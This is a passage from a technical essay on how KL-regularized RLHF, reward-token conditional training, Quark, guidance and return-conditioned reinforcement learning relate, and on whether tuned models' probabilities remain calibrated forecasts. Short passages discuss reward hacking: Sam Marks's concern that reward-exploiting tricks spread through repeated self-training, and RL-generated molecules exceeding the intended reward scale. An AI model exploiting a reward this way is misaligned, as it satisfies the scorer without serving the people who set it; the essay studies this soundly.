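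The difference could be larger for calibration. A KL threshold fixes how far the network has moved from the original. Many distributions lie at that distance, and only one of them is the tilted distribution for a given reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention an observation that their account doesn't explain. In one set of RLHF experiments, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance throughout training. Tilting can produce the same relationship. If rewards under the original model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ√(2·KL) for every β. But each point on that curve is the end of a run with a different β, while the experiments tracked single runs during training. So the similarity between the curves isn't enough to show that a network passes through tilted distributions as it learns.

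When Mukobi and colleagues tried many training settings for RLHF, 37% of the runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. Software errors can also go unnoticed. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that some ways of writing the KL penalty as a loss function don't give the intended gradient, even on average. A run that uses one of them may be optimizing a different objective from the one its stated β implies, with a different optimum.

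### Forward and reverse KL

When a network can't match its target, the direction of the KL divergence affects what kind of error it makes. Training with log loss minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π*, π), which averages over text from the target. KL-regularized fine-tuning minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π, π*), which averages over text from the network. Researchers use the reverse direction partly because it is convenient. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that the forward direction needs samples from the target, which are hard to get, whereas a network can always sample from itself.

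Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.495 to algebraic proofs of some theorem, 0.495 to geometric proofs and 0.01 to wrong ones. Suppose also that the only networks training can produce are the two in this table.

| Network | Algebraic | Geometric | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

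The broad network would score better on log loss, but the narrow one would do better under KL-regularized fine-tuning. If the narrow network stopped writing geometric proofs altogether, its forward KL would be infinite, but its reverse KL would rise only to 0.69. Reverse KL is averaged over the network's own samples, which would not include the missing half of the target. The narrow network is correct more often, but it is a very poor forecast of correct proofs because it gives geometric ones a probability of 0.01 when they make up half of them.

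Hubinger and colleagues take mode collapse, the loss of variety after reinforcement learning, as a sign that tuned models may depart from the theoretical optimum in other ways. They don't think mode collapse is necessarily bad for safety, because a model with more varied output often writes things that no person would, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants it to predict people.

Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. There are three tokens and 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The original model's sequences pass about 35% of the time. The network being trained chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last, and therefore can't represent the conditional distribution.

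At β = 0.2, the trained network put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 and below, it concentrated on one of these. The six other passing sequences, which make up about 49% of the true conditional distribution, received almost no probability. Weakening the penalty moved the target closer to the conditional distribution but moved the trained network further from it.

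The network of this kind with the lowest forward KL kept much more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences passed, hardly more than before training. Conditional training also minimizes forward KL, so a network that can't represent its good branch will tend to generate some bad text.

### How close trained language models come

Kruszewski and colleagues tested these ideas on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checkable proofs in Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with up to 256 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and no KL penalty, the model succeeded on the first attempt much more often than the original model. But the original model did equally well when both had around 16 attempts, and better when they had more. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model wrote the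 same proof 16 times.

This run had β = 0, so it had no conditional distribution as its unique target. The run with β = 0.1 is a better test of the equivalence. That model lost the ability to solve only three problems, but it also improved on fewer problems than the model trained with β = 0. By the formula for yes-or-no rewards, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 would succeed at least 80% of the time on any problem that the original model solves more than once in about 5,500 attempts. The trained model still solved some problems in less than a fifth of its attempts. Some of the gap may come from testing on new problems, and the training lasted only 200 steps. Even so, the model seems to have stopped well short of its tilted distribution while keeping much of its original variety.

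The identity for J also gives a more direct check, since it can be rearranged as KL(π, π*) = log Z − J(π)/β. A researcher can estimate J from the tuned model's samples and Z by averaging exp(r/β) over the original model's samples. The estimate of Z becomes unreliable when β is small and a few rare texts dominate the average, but with yes-or-no rewards it requires only the original model's pass rate.

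A model can match its target and still produce little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual explanation for low variety puts too much weight on reverse KL. With a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target often has a single peak. If the original model writes one correct proof 1,000 times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the target keeps that ratio at any β, so a model that almost always writes the first is conditioning correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues also get more variety with small changes to the rewards, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. Their correction seems right to me, but it doesn't explain Dymetman's small model, which collapsed even though its target was broad.

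The direction of the penalty can be chosen separately from the direction of the fit, and it changes the target. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for a forward penalty, KL(π0, π), which is no longer a tilted distribution. With log pass rates as rewards and β = 1, the three cities would get 0.760, 0.219 and 0.022, which no longer match Bayes' rule exactly. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward penalties preserve variety better than reverse ones in practice. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that they don't guarantee it, since one strategy still gets nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. At β = 0.1, Canberra would get 0.957 under the forward penalty and 0.9998 under the reverse one.

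### Fitting a stated target

Generative distributional control (GDC) lies between conditional training and KL-regularized fine-tuning. The developer writes down a target distribution, then trains the network to match it by minimizing forward KL. To stop a model from swearing, for example, the target is π0(x) · b(x) / Z, where π0 is the original model, b(x) is 1 for text without swear words and 0 otherwise, and Z is the share of the original model's text that is clean. Clean texts keep their relative probabilities. GDC can also target averages, such as making half of all generated biographies about women. That constraint applies to the whole distribution and can't be expressed as a pass/fail test on a single biography.

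The network learns from its own samples, as in reinforcement learning, but each sample is weighted by its target probability divided by its current probability. If the target is the good branch and the network still has its original probabilities, Canberra gets a weight of 1.30, Sydney 0.58 and Melbourne 0.29. As the network approaches the target, all the weights approach 1 and training no longer favors making Canberra more likely.

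Korbak, Perez and Buckley use GDC to argue that KL-regularized fine-tuning works because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximizes reward. Reinforcement learning without the KL term degenerates, while GDC, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as KL-regularized fine-tuning. Korbak sees the conceptual difference as being that GDC's developers choose the target distribution explicitly, while in RLHF the reward and β determine it implicitly.

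Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of methods that share one target, the original model conditioned on a correct proof, but use different divergences, ranging from forward to reverse KL. In their Lean experiments, a setting near the forward end solved the most problems within 256 attempts, and settings near the reverse end matched reinforcement learning's success rate on the first attempt. They also show that if all the samples come from the original model, the forward method reduces to ordinary log-loss training on the proofs that passed. This is close to conditional training with the bad segments removed.

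But forward KL doesn't always lead to a conditional distribution. SuperHF, the method of Mukobi and colleagues, repeatedly samples 16 answers, trains on the best one and adds a forward KL penalty for leaving the original model. They describe this as a heuristic Bayesian update. For a fixed set of selected answers, a weighted average of the selected text's distribution and the original distribution minimizes their loss. With equal weights, bad text would keep half of its original probability even if the selection removed all of it, whereas conditioning on a good verdict would leave it with none.

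### What each route leaves behind

Even perfect fine-tuning conditions the original network's distribution, which may not match the corpus. Suppose the network gave Canberra 0.75, Sydney 0.22 and Melbourne 0.03 instead of their true shares. With log pass rates as the reward and β = 1, fine-tuning would give Canberra 0.878, although only 78.3% of the good text in the corpus names it. Conditional training can correct such an error because it compares the good branch directly with marked text from the corpus, which fine-tuning on the model's own samples does not do.

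Conditional training keeps both branches and an estimate of P(good) in one network, whereas fine-tuning overwrites the original distribution with the new one. A developer who has saved a copy of the original model can work out the implied reward up to a constant, since r(x) = β log [π(x) / π0(x)] + β log Z at the optimum. Without that copy, the developer can't tell from the tuned probabilities how much came from the corpus and how much from the scorer.

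It is less clear how much fine-tuning overwrites in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning often preserves more of a model's earlier knowledge than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, which pulls probability away from old behaviour to cover all of the new examples. Reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which can move the model towards the new task and leave the rest mostly unchanged. This tendency makes a tuned model lose some of the good answers to a question, but it may also protect the model's knowledge of other subjects.

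## The view that a reward-conditioned model is a policy

In online debates about RLHF, some participants argue that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts anything. If the model gives a word 0.6, they say, that number only measures how good the word would be, by a standard nobody can inspect. They apply this to supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as to reinforcement learning. If they are right, a reward-conditioned model's probabilities after a good token form a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

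After supervised fine-tuning with log loss, a language model is still forecasting, but about a different population. Suppose the people who write the example answers open with "Hello" 80% of the time and "Hi" 20% of the time, and both are equally good. A measure of goodness would give the two words the same number, but log loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Conditional training uses the same loss and only adds a token to the input. Even the tilted distribution of KL-regularized fine-tuning doesn't measure goodness alone, because it includes the original frequencies as a factor.

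The critics also point out that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. That is a good reason to expect larger errors in the model's probabilities and to measure them, but it doesn't change what the probabilities represent.

The log-loss argument assumes that the text already exists, that the requested token precedes some of it, and that the sampler uses the network's probabilities unchanged. People who want better output often break all three assumptions.

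### Training on the model's own samples

Log loss can correct a network's wrong frequencies only if the training text comes from another source. When the network trains on its own samples, log loss corrects nothing, because any distribution fits its own samples perfectly. Selecting samples with a scorer then shifts the distribution towards higher scores, with no outside text to correct the shift.

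*Quark*, by Ximing Lu and colleagues, trains a language model in this way. In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write fewer toxic continuations. They sampled continuations of 85,000 prompts from the original model, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored each one from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic). They sorted the continuations by score, divided them into five equal parts and gave each part its own reward token. They then trained the model on all five parts with ordinary next-token prediction, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

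For the next round, the researchers put the top token before each prompt, sampled new continuations and added them to the pool. They then re-sorted the whole pool, reassigned the tokens and retrained the model, and repeated these steps for many rounds. They also used the top token at test time. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic was 3.5%, compared with 52% for the original GPT-2 and 4.4% for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

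In this experiment, the pool started with the original model's continuations and grew with the tuned model's responses to the top token, so it never contained a continuation written by a person. The researchers re-sorted the pool each round, which raised the standard for the top token. Suppose every round adds a batch of the same size, the network fits the pool perfectly and there is no KL penalty. For a single prompt, the top token at first stands for the best 20% of the original model's continuations. The second pool holds one batch from the original model and one from that best 20%, so its top fifth covers only the best 6.7% of what the original model would write. A third batch narrows this to 2.9%.

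The experiment shows the same kind of drift. The text generated after each of the five tokens became less toxic from round to round, so even the lowest token came to stand for milder text. The model's probabilities after the top token could match the current pool exactly but not the previous round's pool, let alone good text written by people.

The KL penalty adds another departure. In the form that *Quark* uses, the loss is lowest when each next-token probability equals

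(pool frequency + β · original probability) / (1 + β)

With the default β of 0.05, the ideal distribution is about 95% pool and 5% original model. If a word never occurs in the top fifth of the pool but the original model gave it 0.10, its ideal probability after the top token is about 0.005 rather than 0, so the network does not quite predict even its own pool.

The method also depends on sampling from the tuned model. When the researchers drew all samples from the original model instead, the chance of a toxic continuation on validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% with the full method.

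Another of their experiments suggests that rewarding a model can make its probabilities less accurate, even when its top guesses improve. They rewarded GPT-2 for repeating itself less and then tested it on real Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 26.2, compared with 24.2 for a model trained by plain maximum likelihood, a difference in log loss of about 0.08 per token. But the tuned model's top guess was right slightly more often, 41.6% of the time against 39.6%.

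### When log loss becomes reinforcement learning

Training on one's own samples also blurs the line between the two kinds of training. Let p(x) be the good branch, and let r(x) be 1 if the scorer passes x and 0 otherwise. The share of the model's samples that pass is Σ p(x) r(x), and the direction that raises it fastest is

∇ Σ p(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is also the average direction in which log loss moves the good branch, if the training data are fresh samples from that branch and only the passing samples get the good token again. So the first step of each round is a reinforcement learning step on the pass rate. Later steps differ because the samples no longer come from the current network. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes a simple case of this, in which log loss on a model's own answers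 is a policy gradient that gives every answer equal credit.

Their experiment separates the two stages well. They put a written comment before each answer in place of a good token, for example a reviewer's remark that a solution is correct and clear. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the original model's answers to mathematics problems, each preceded by a comment from GPT-5-nano. Ideally, this stage produces the original model's distribution conditioned on the comment. In later rounds, they prompted the model with a favourable comment, had GPT-5-nano write a new comment on the resulting answer, and trained the model on that answer with the new comment in front.

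The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% for the original model, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the later rounds. GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, reached 38.4%. Conditioning on a fixed set of answers thus accounted for 1.8 points of the gain, and training on the model's own responses for the other 9.9. Even in the fixed set, half the answers were right regardless of how often the original model succeeded, because the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer to each problem.

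Comments about length set off a feedback loop. When the requests asked for concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, GPT-5-nano praised them for being concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove those comments to keep training stable. A forecast of what people call concise would have had a fixed target, but here the length that counted as concise fell as the answers got shorter.

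### Where repeated selection leads

The capital of Australia example shows how quickly such a loop can change the model's probabilities. If a new rater judges each answer and each pool contains only the model's latest answers after the good token, every round adds one more independent approval. Running t rounds therefore has the same effect as KL-regularized fine-tuning with β = 1/t, and the probability of Canberra reaches 0.9998 after ten rounds. That probability is perfectly calibrated to the good answers in its own pool, but good text in the original corpus still names Canberra 78.3% of the time.

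*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same equivalence holds for ordinary retraining on selected outputs, if people choose from a very large number of candidates each time. A model repeatedly retrained only on selected outputs converges on the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce.

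With a fixed classifier and a fixed threshold, a second round would change nothing, because repeating the same classification adds no information. *Quark* keeps the classifier fixed but raises the threshold, so further rounds continue to change the model.

Ferbach and colleagues considered a more accidental loop, in which nobody intends to do reinforcement learning. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures and choose one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures end up in public datasets that later models train on. With four candidates, a picture can become at most four times as likely in one round, but its probability can grow by up to the same factor again in the next. If selected model output enters text corpora in the same way, a developer who trains only on "existing" text may still be fitting the output of earlier models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving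 Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the outputs can change what users like, in which case the scorer changes too.

Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses agents that first imitate people and then train on their own attempts. If the human demonstrators never knock over a vase, a good model of them will rarely do so either, even if the reward ignores vases, because it predicts what people would do. But over many rounds of this training, broken vases or tricks that exploit the reward could become common in the data, and the model would then reproduce them as normal, high-scoring behaviour.

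Marks expects such changes to be slow at first, because a new strategy starts out rare in the data, so people would have time to give it low scores. But Marks also concedes that a harmful strategy may differ only slightly from a harmless one, and could then spread suddenly. A model that fits human behaviour more exactly is safer but produces less that is new, so some of the improvement in later rounds depends on errors in the original forecast.

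The essay suggests keeping a fixed share of human data in the pool, such as half. In the Canberra example, when half the pool comes from the original corpus and half from the model's latest answers, the good branch levels off at about 0.87 instead of approaching 1, though this still isn't the frequency in good human text. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that real data limit how far the distribution can drift, while the expected reward still ends up above its starting level.

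### Requests that the data barely support

During training, the scorer rates a text, and the rating determines the token. A user reverses this order by choosing the token before the text is generated. Luo and colleagues describe the feedback as a dependent variable in training and an independent variable in use. The reversal doesn't make the forecast worse as long as the user's request resembles the conditions in the data. But log loss weights each condition by how often it occurs in training, so a condition that never occurs has no weight, and the network can output anything after it without raising the loss.

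Users of decision transformers generally request a return above the theoretical maximum. The problem lasts through the episode because, according to Wang and colleagues, the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent earns it. If the first target is 10 points above the best possible total, every later target is at least 10 points above what the agent can still earn, and the network never returns to conditions it saw in training. They also say that performance suffers when the target is too high or too low. A user who tries several targets and keeps the one with the best results is tuning a policy. A user could do the same with a language model that reads a numerical reward in its prompt, for example by asking for 2 when the training rewards stopped at 1.

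A request can also lie outside the data even when each part of it is ordinary. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model, to write molecules as strings of characters. A list of some of the molecule's properties, such as its weight or number of rings, came before each string. When they requested property lists from real molecules that the model hadn't seen, a single attempt satisfied more than 95% of the properties on average. That is close to the 100% that an ideal conditional distribution would reach, since a program computes the properties from the finished molecule.

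They then wrote 24 reward functions for trade-offs that chemists care about and worked out the ideal properties for each. They compared three ways of getting high reward: requesting the ideal properties directly, reinforcement learning, and a form of guidance. On their scale, the unconditioned model's average reward is 0 and the reward for the ideal properties is 1. The median score was 0.78 for the direct request, 0.59 for reinforcement learning after 2,000 steps, and 0.56 for the best version of guidance.

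For four of the 24 functions, however, the direct request did worse than both alternatives. These functions rewarded a high value of one property and a low value of another, but the two usually rise together, so few molecules in the training data had the combination. The worst case was a reward for drug-like molecules that don't dissolve easily in fat. The direct request scored −0.14, below the model with no request, while guidance and reinforcement learning both scored 0.59. The network's predictions were excellent for common requests but useless for this one, and its probabilities don't indicate which case applies.

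Reinforcement learning departed from the data in a different way, by producing valid molecules quite unlike any in the training set. On some rewards without an upper limit, these molecules scored well above 1, and as high as 2.84. Peysakhovich and Berman are unsure whether to call this reward hacking or legitimate optimization. Either way, this is how a reward-seeking policy behaves, and a forecast of molecules with stated properties has no such tendency.

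A network's output may also hardly depend on the request. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, trained simulated robots on actions labelled with their advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. On 20 tasks, raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the robots' actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Such a network is a poor policy because requesting better actions hardly helps. It is also a poor conditional forecast, since actions with different labels differed in the data. The language models responded much more to the request. On one set of mathematics problems, the model of Luo and colleagues got 68.5% right after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a scathing one.

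Even a network that follows requests perfectly won't necessarily maximize anything. Zhou and Levine point out that requesting an exact advantage makes actions with a higher advantage less likely, as well as those with a lower one. This is correct for a forecast, since the better actions don't match the request, but it is a problem for users who want the best result. They have a reason to request a higher advantage than the data contain, or to change how they sample.

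### Guidance

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the good branch and the unmarked branch. It comes from image generation, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) adapted it to language models. If a continuation is twice as likely after the good token as without it, guidance multiplies its unmarked probability by 2^w, where the user chooses the exponent w:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · (p(x | good) / p(x))^w

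At w = 0 this is the unmarked branch. At w = 1 the two factors of p(x) cancel and leave p(x | good), the good branch. For any other w, Bayes' rule lets us replace the ratio with P(good | x) / P(good). Since P(good) is the same for every x, it disappears when we renormalize:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · P(good | x)^w

This is the tilted distribution for the reward log P(good | x) with β = 1/w. A user can therefore reproduce the effect of a weaker KL penalty, or of several rounds of selection, by raising w at sampling time.

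The table applies the formula to the capital example, again with independent raters. The last two columns show how often a rater would approve an answer from each distribution, and the distribution's average log loss on good text from the corpus.

| w | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Approval | Log loss on good text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.690 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.203 | 0.014 | 0.788 | 0.58 |
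| 2 | 0.893 | 0.103 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.76 |

Approval and the forecast both improve as w increases to 1. Above 1, approval keeps rising but the forecast gets worse, and at w = 3 the forecast is worse than it would be without the token.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that approval can't fall when a policy is multiplied by a non-negative, increasing function of advantage. For the good branch, the proof is short. If a(x) is the pass rate of x and E is the average over the unmarked branch, the good branch passes at a rate of E[a²] / E[a], which is at least E[a] because E[a²] is never less than E[a]². So even plain conditioning, with w = 1, improves the policy, and the good branch can still be an exact forecast. Only a larger w forces a choice between the two.

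In simulated robot tasks, Frans and colleagues trained a network to predict actions from the goal that past attempts had reached, and compared w = 1 with w = 3. At w = 3, success at moving a cube using only camera images rose from 13% to 37%, and success in a very large maze rose from 4% to 30%. Success fell on a few tasks, such as a maze with teleporters, where it dropped from 46% to 41%. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and that they tested the method only in simulation.

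### Why token-by-token guidance is only approximate

The formula describes whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time, applying the exponent to each next-token distribution and renormalizing at each step. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) notes that later analyses of image models found it generally incorrect to interpret guidance as sampling from a tilted distribution. A small example shows why this interpretation also fails for text.

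Suppose half of all replies begin with "Thanks" and half with "Honestly", and a fixed toxicity classifier passes 90% of the first kind and 45% of the second. In the good branch, "Thanks" has a probability of 0.667. Exact tilting would leave this unchanged for every positive w, because each finished reply has a pass probability of 0 or 1, and raising either to the power w has no effect. Token-by-token guidance instead raises the chance of passing after the first word, 0.9 or 0.45, to the power w. With w = 3, it gives "Thanks" a probability of 0.889, while the word's frequency in good text and its probability under the tilted distribution are both still 0.667.

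This may explain why a larger w could still help in some experiments by Frans and colleagues. They labelled an action good whenever its estimated advantage was at least zero, so by their own theory w should have made no difference. Their networks build each action from noise in many small steps, and a half-finished action, like a half-finished sentence, has an intermediate chance of turning out well.

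Guidance also magnifies the network's errors. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 in the unmarked branch and 0.001 in the good branch. With w = 3, its weight before renormalizing is 0.0001 × 10³, or 0.1. If the unmarked probability should also have been 0.001, guidance has turned an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point into one of about ten points. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) deals with this by excluding tokens that are very unlikely under the ordinary prompt. The paper acknowledges that this cut-off departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance but finds that it performs well.

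Other versions move further from the good branch. Peysakhovich and Berman combine many requests, weighting each by its reward, to favour tokens that lead to high reward if the model then continues as before. Zhou and Levine use the difference between a high request and a low one. With good and bad tokens, their method would multiply p(x) by the odds of passing instead of the probability of passing, so setting w = 1 would no longer be guaranteed to give the good branch.

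Peysakhovich and Berman also tried to train guidance into the model. Fifty steps of training on guided probabilities gave later reinforcement learning a head start. Alternating between this training and reinforcement learning was unstable. They suspect the conditional predictions were out of date because the model was now writing different molecules from those it had learned to describe.

### Declining these choices

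Defenders of the forecasting view can reply that none of this is part of conditional training. A developer can train on a fixed corpus of human text, as Korbak and colleagues did. A user can then condition on a token that precedes plenty of real text, leave the guidance weight w at 1 and sample from the unaltered probabilities. In that case the log-loss argument applies in full. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes that guidance is not standard practice for language models.

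I find this reply convincing for the request and the exponent, which a user can change from one prompt to the next.

It is weaker for the training data, because no sampling setting restores the frequencies of human text to a model that has been trained for ten rounds on its own output. The user might not notice, since such a model can look perfectly calibrated when tested on its own samples. Only a comparison with text from outside the training loop would reveal the drift.

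In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a developer who stopped before the model trained on its own responses would have given up most of the improvement. Some robotics researchers already make several of these choices together. *Value as Memory* (2026) trains on the robot's own attempts, resets the threshold for a good action in every round, and samples with w of at least 1. In such a system, the label "good" doesn't refer to a fixed population of attempts, so anyone who wants to read the model's probabilities as forecasts would first have to specify which round's attempts they are about.

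## Whether probability under the good token measures the truth of an answer

Suppose people wrote the whole corpus, the user samples from the unaltered probabilities, and the scorer gives the good token to all correct answers and no others. Given the good token, a network that fits this corpus perfectly assigns each answer a probability equal to its share of the correct texts. That probability may still be a badly calibrated estimate of whether the answer is true, because the share also depends on how often writers give the answer when it is true.

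### A formula for the good branch

Take a question with several possible answers, and fix the preceding text. Let P(truth is k) be the chance that k is the true answer, given everything in that text, and let a_k be the chance that a writer says k when k is true. A text that says k gets the good token only if k is true, so the chance of a good text that says k is P(truth is k) · a_k. These products add up to the total share of good texts, and dividing by that total gives

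P(says k | good) = P(truth is k) · a_k / Σ_j P(truth is j) · a_j

If a_k is the same for every possible answer, it cancels, and an answer's probability under the good token equals the credence that the answer is true. Otherwise, the two differ.

Suppose the text describes a kind of morning that rain follows 30% of the time, and writers predict either rain or dry weather. If they are right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days, correct predictions of rain make up 0.27 of all cases and correct predictions of dry weather make up 0.63, so the good branch gives rain a probability of 0.27/0.90, or 0.3. It would also give 0.3 if they were right only 60% of the time on both kinds of day. The good branch matches the true frequency of rain as long as writers are equally accurate on rainy and dry days.

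Now suppose the writers know nothing beyond the text and guess rain 30% of the time. They are right on 30% of rainy days and 70% of dry ones, so the good branch gives rain a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.155. It is overconfident in dry weather because guesses of "dry" are right more often and so get the good token more often. If every writer named the more likely outcome, no correct text would predict rain, and the good branch would give it a probability of zero.

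The good branch multiplies the true odds of rain by a_rain / a_dry. If writers correctly predict 80% of rainy days and 95% of dry ones, this lowers a probability of 0.30 only to 0.27. The good branch's probability is therefore close to a credence when writers are well informed, but it can be far from one when they guess. People are most likely to want a credence on questions that writers find hard.

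For a yes-or-no question, the network's other probabilities can repair the error. When a forecast of dry weather is wrong, it must have rained, so

P(rain) = P(good) · P(says rain | good) + P(bad) · P(says dry | bad)

For the guessing writers, this is 0.58 × 0.155 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.30. The method fails with three or more possible answers, because the bad token means only that the stated answer was false. Bayes' rule still gives the pass rate of each answer, which here is the chance that a writer who gives that answer is right. For a forecast of rain, that chance is 0.30 if the writer is guessing and 0.79 if the writer is right 90% of the time, because a well-informed writer's forecast is itself evidence of rain.

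### When the text also reports the outcome

The error is larger if each text also records what happened, as in "Forecast: rain. Outcome: rain." A text is still good only if the forecast came true, so every good text that forecasts rain also records rain. After the good token and "Forecast: rain. Outcome:", a perfectly fitted model therefore gives rain a probability of 1. That is correct for good text but wrong for the weather, because if the model wrote the forecast itself, rain will follow on only 30% of such days. After "Forecast: dry. Outcome:", the model would be just as certain of dry weather, so its prediction of the outcome depends entirely on which forecast it sampled.

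### Luck in return-conditioned reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises when an agent's success depends partly on chance. Conditioning on success selects for lucky episodes as well as good actions, but the agent can repeat only the actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes this argument about decision transformers and related methods, with an example from gambling.

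One published example is a game with three actions, which past players chose equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the other gamble never earns exactly 1. Among episodes that earned 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third the first gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 will therefore take the first gamble a third of the time and earn −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the model's probabilities already match the true frequencies among episodes that earned 1.

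Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if, given the history and the agent's actions, the request doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment will do next. The good token in the weather example doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the probability of rain after "Forecast: rain" from 0.3 to 1.

They tested ordinary return conditioning on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent that failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average was 1 in each. Return conditioning averaged −0.02 in the gambling game and 0.57 in 2048. Using all five million frames of the 2048 data instead of 5% of them made no difference. For Connect Four, the paper's table gives 0.8, but its text gives at most 0.2. Both figures are below the 0.99 reached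 by their own method, which conditions on average returns.

Conditions under which return conditioning does work come from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The environment must respond to actions almost deterministically, enough past episodes must have earned the requested return, and the request must fall by each reward as the agent earns it. The gap between the requested return and the average return is then at most

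ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance at each step that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the share of past episodes that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps. Take a single decision with ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1. If half of past episodes earned the requested return, the gap is at most 0.04. If only 1% did, the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing, because luck could account for every success.

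In the earlier example, a choice between a steady reward and a long shot, requesting the steady reward would solve the problem, but sometimes no request helps. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but past players chose it only 10% of the time, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and they chose it 90% of the time. Successes with each action make up 9% of all episodes, so conditioning on success gives each action a probability of one half. The resulting agent succeeds 50% of the time, although always choosing the first action would succeed 90% of the time.

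The problem still attracts theoretical work. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) gives explicit estimates of how policies and their values depend on the environment's transition probabilities, including when the environment is nearly deterministic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the imitation of lucky episodes among the fundamental limitations of decision transformers.

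### Better answers and worse credences

One reply is that text generation involves no luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats it as deterministic because each token the model chooses is added to the text. In general, an agent that imitates successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck", but a language model can reproduce the distribution of successful texts exactly.

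This reply works if the verdict depends only on the text, as it does for a toxicity classifier or an arithmetic checker. But the verdict on a weather forecast depends on an event outside the text. If the model also writes the outcome line, the finished text will pass any scorer that only checks whether the forecast matches that line, even though the line isn't based on the actual weather.

Plain conditioning can't lower the rate at which answers pass a scorer, and Russo proves the same for success over a whole sequence of decisions. In the weather example, the guessing writers are right 58% of the time, and forecasts sampled from the good branch are right 63.8% of the time. But conditioning makes the probability of rain less accurate, moving it from the correct 0.30 to 0.155.

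Repeating the process widens this gap. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. In the weather example, the model ends up always saying "dry", even though the chance of rain is still 0.3. It is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do with this information.

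The guarantee of improvement holds only when success has one fixed definition and improvement is measured by that definition. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) found that methods that relabel episodes with the outcomes they achieved don't necessarily improve the policy. In the gambling game, earning exactly 1 is a different goal from earning the most on average.

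A strict threshold for success can create the same mismatch. In Russo's example with 100 actions, 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but often produce rewards near 0 or 1, and the remaining one reliably produces about 0.9. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable action, which passes nearly every time, but a very high threshold favours the volatile ones, because only they often come close to 1. Similarly, if a scorer gave the good token only to spectacularly successful forecasts, many of the forecasts with that token would be long shots that happened to come true.

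### Removing luck from the condition

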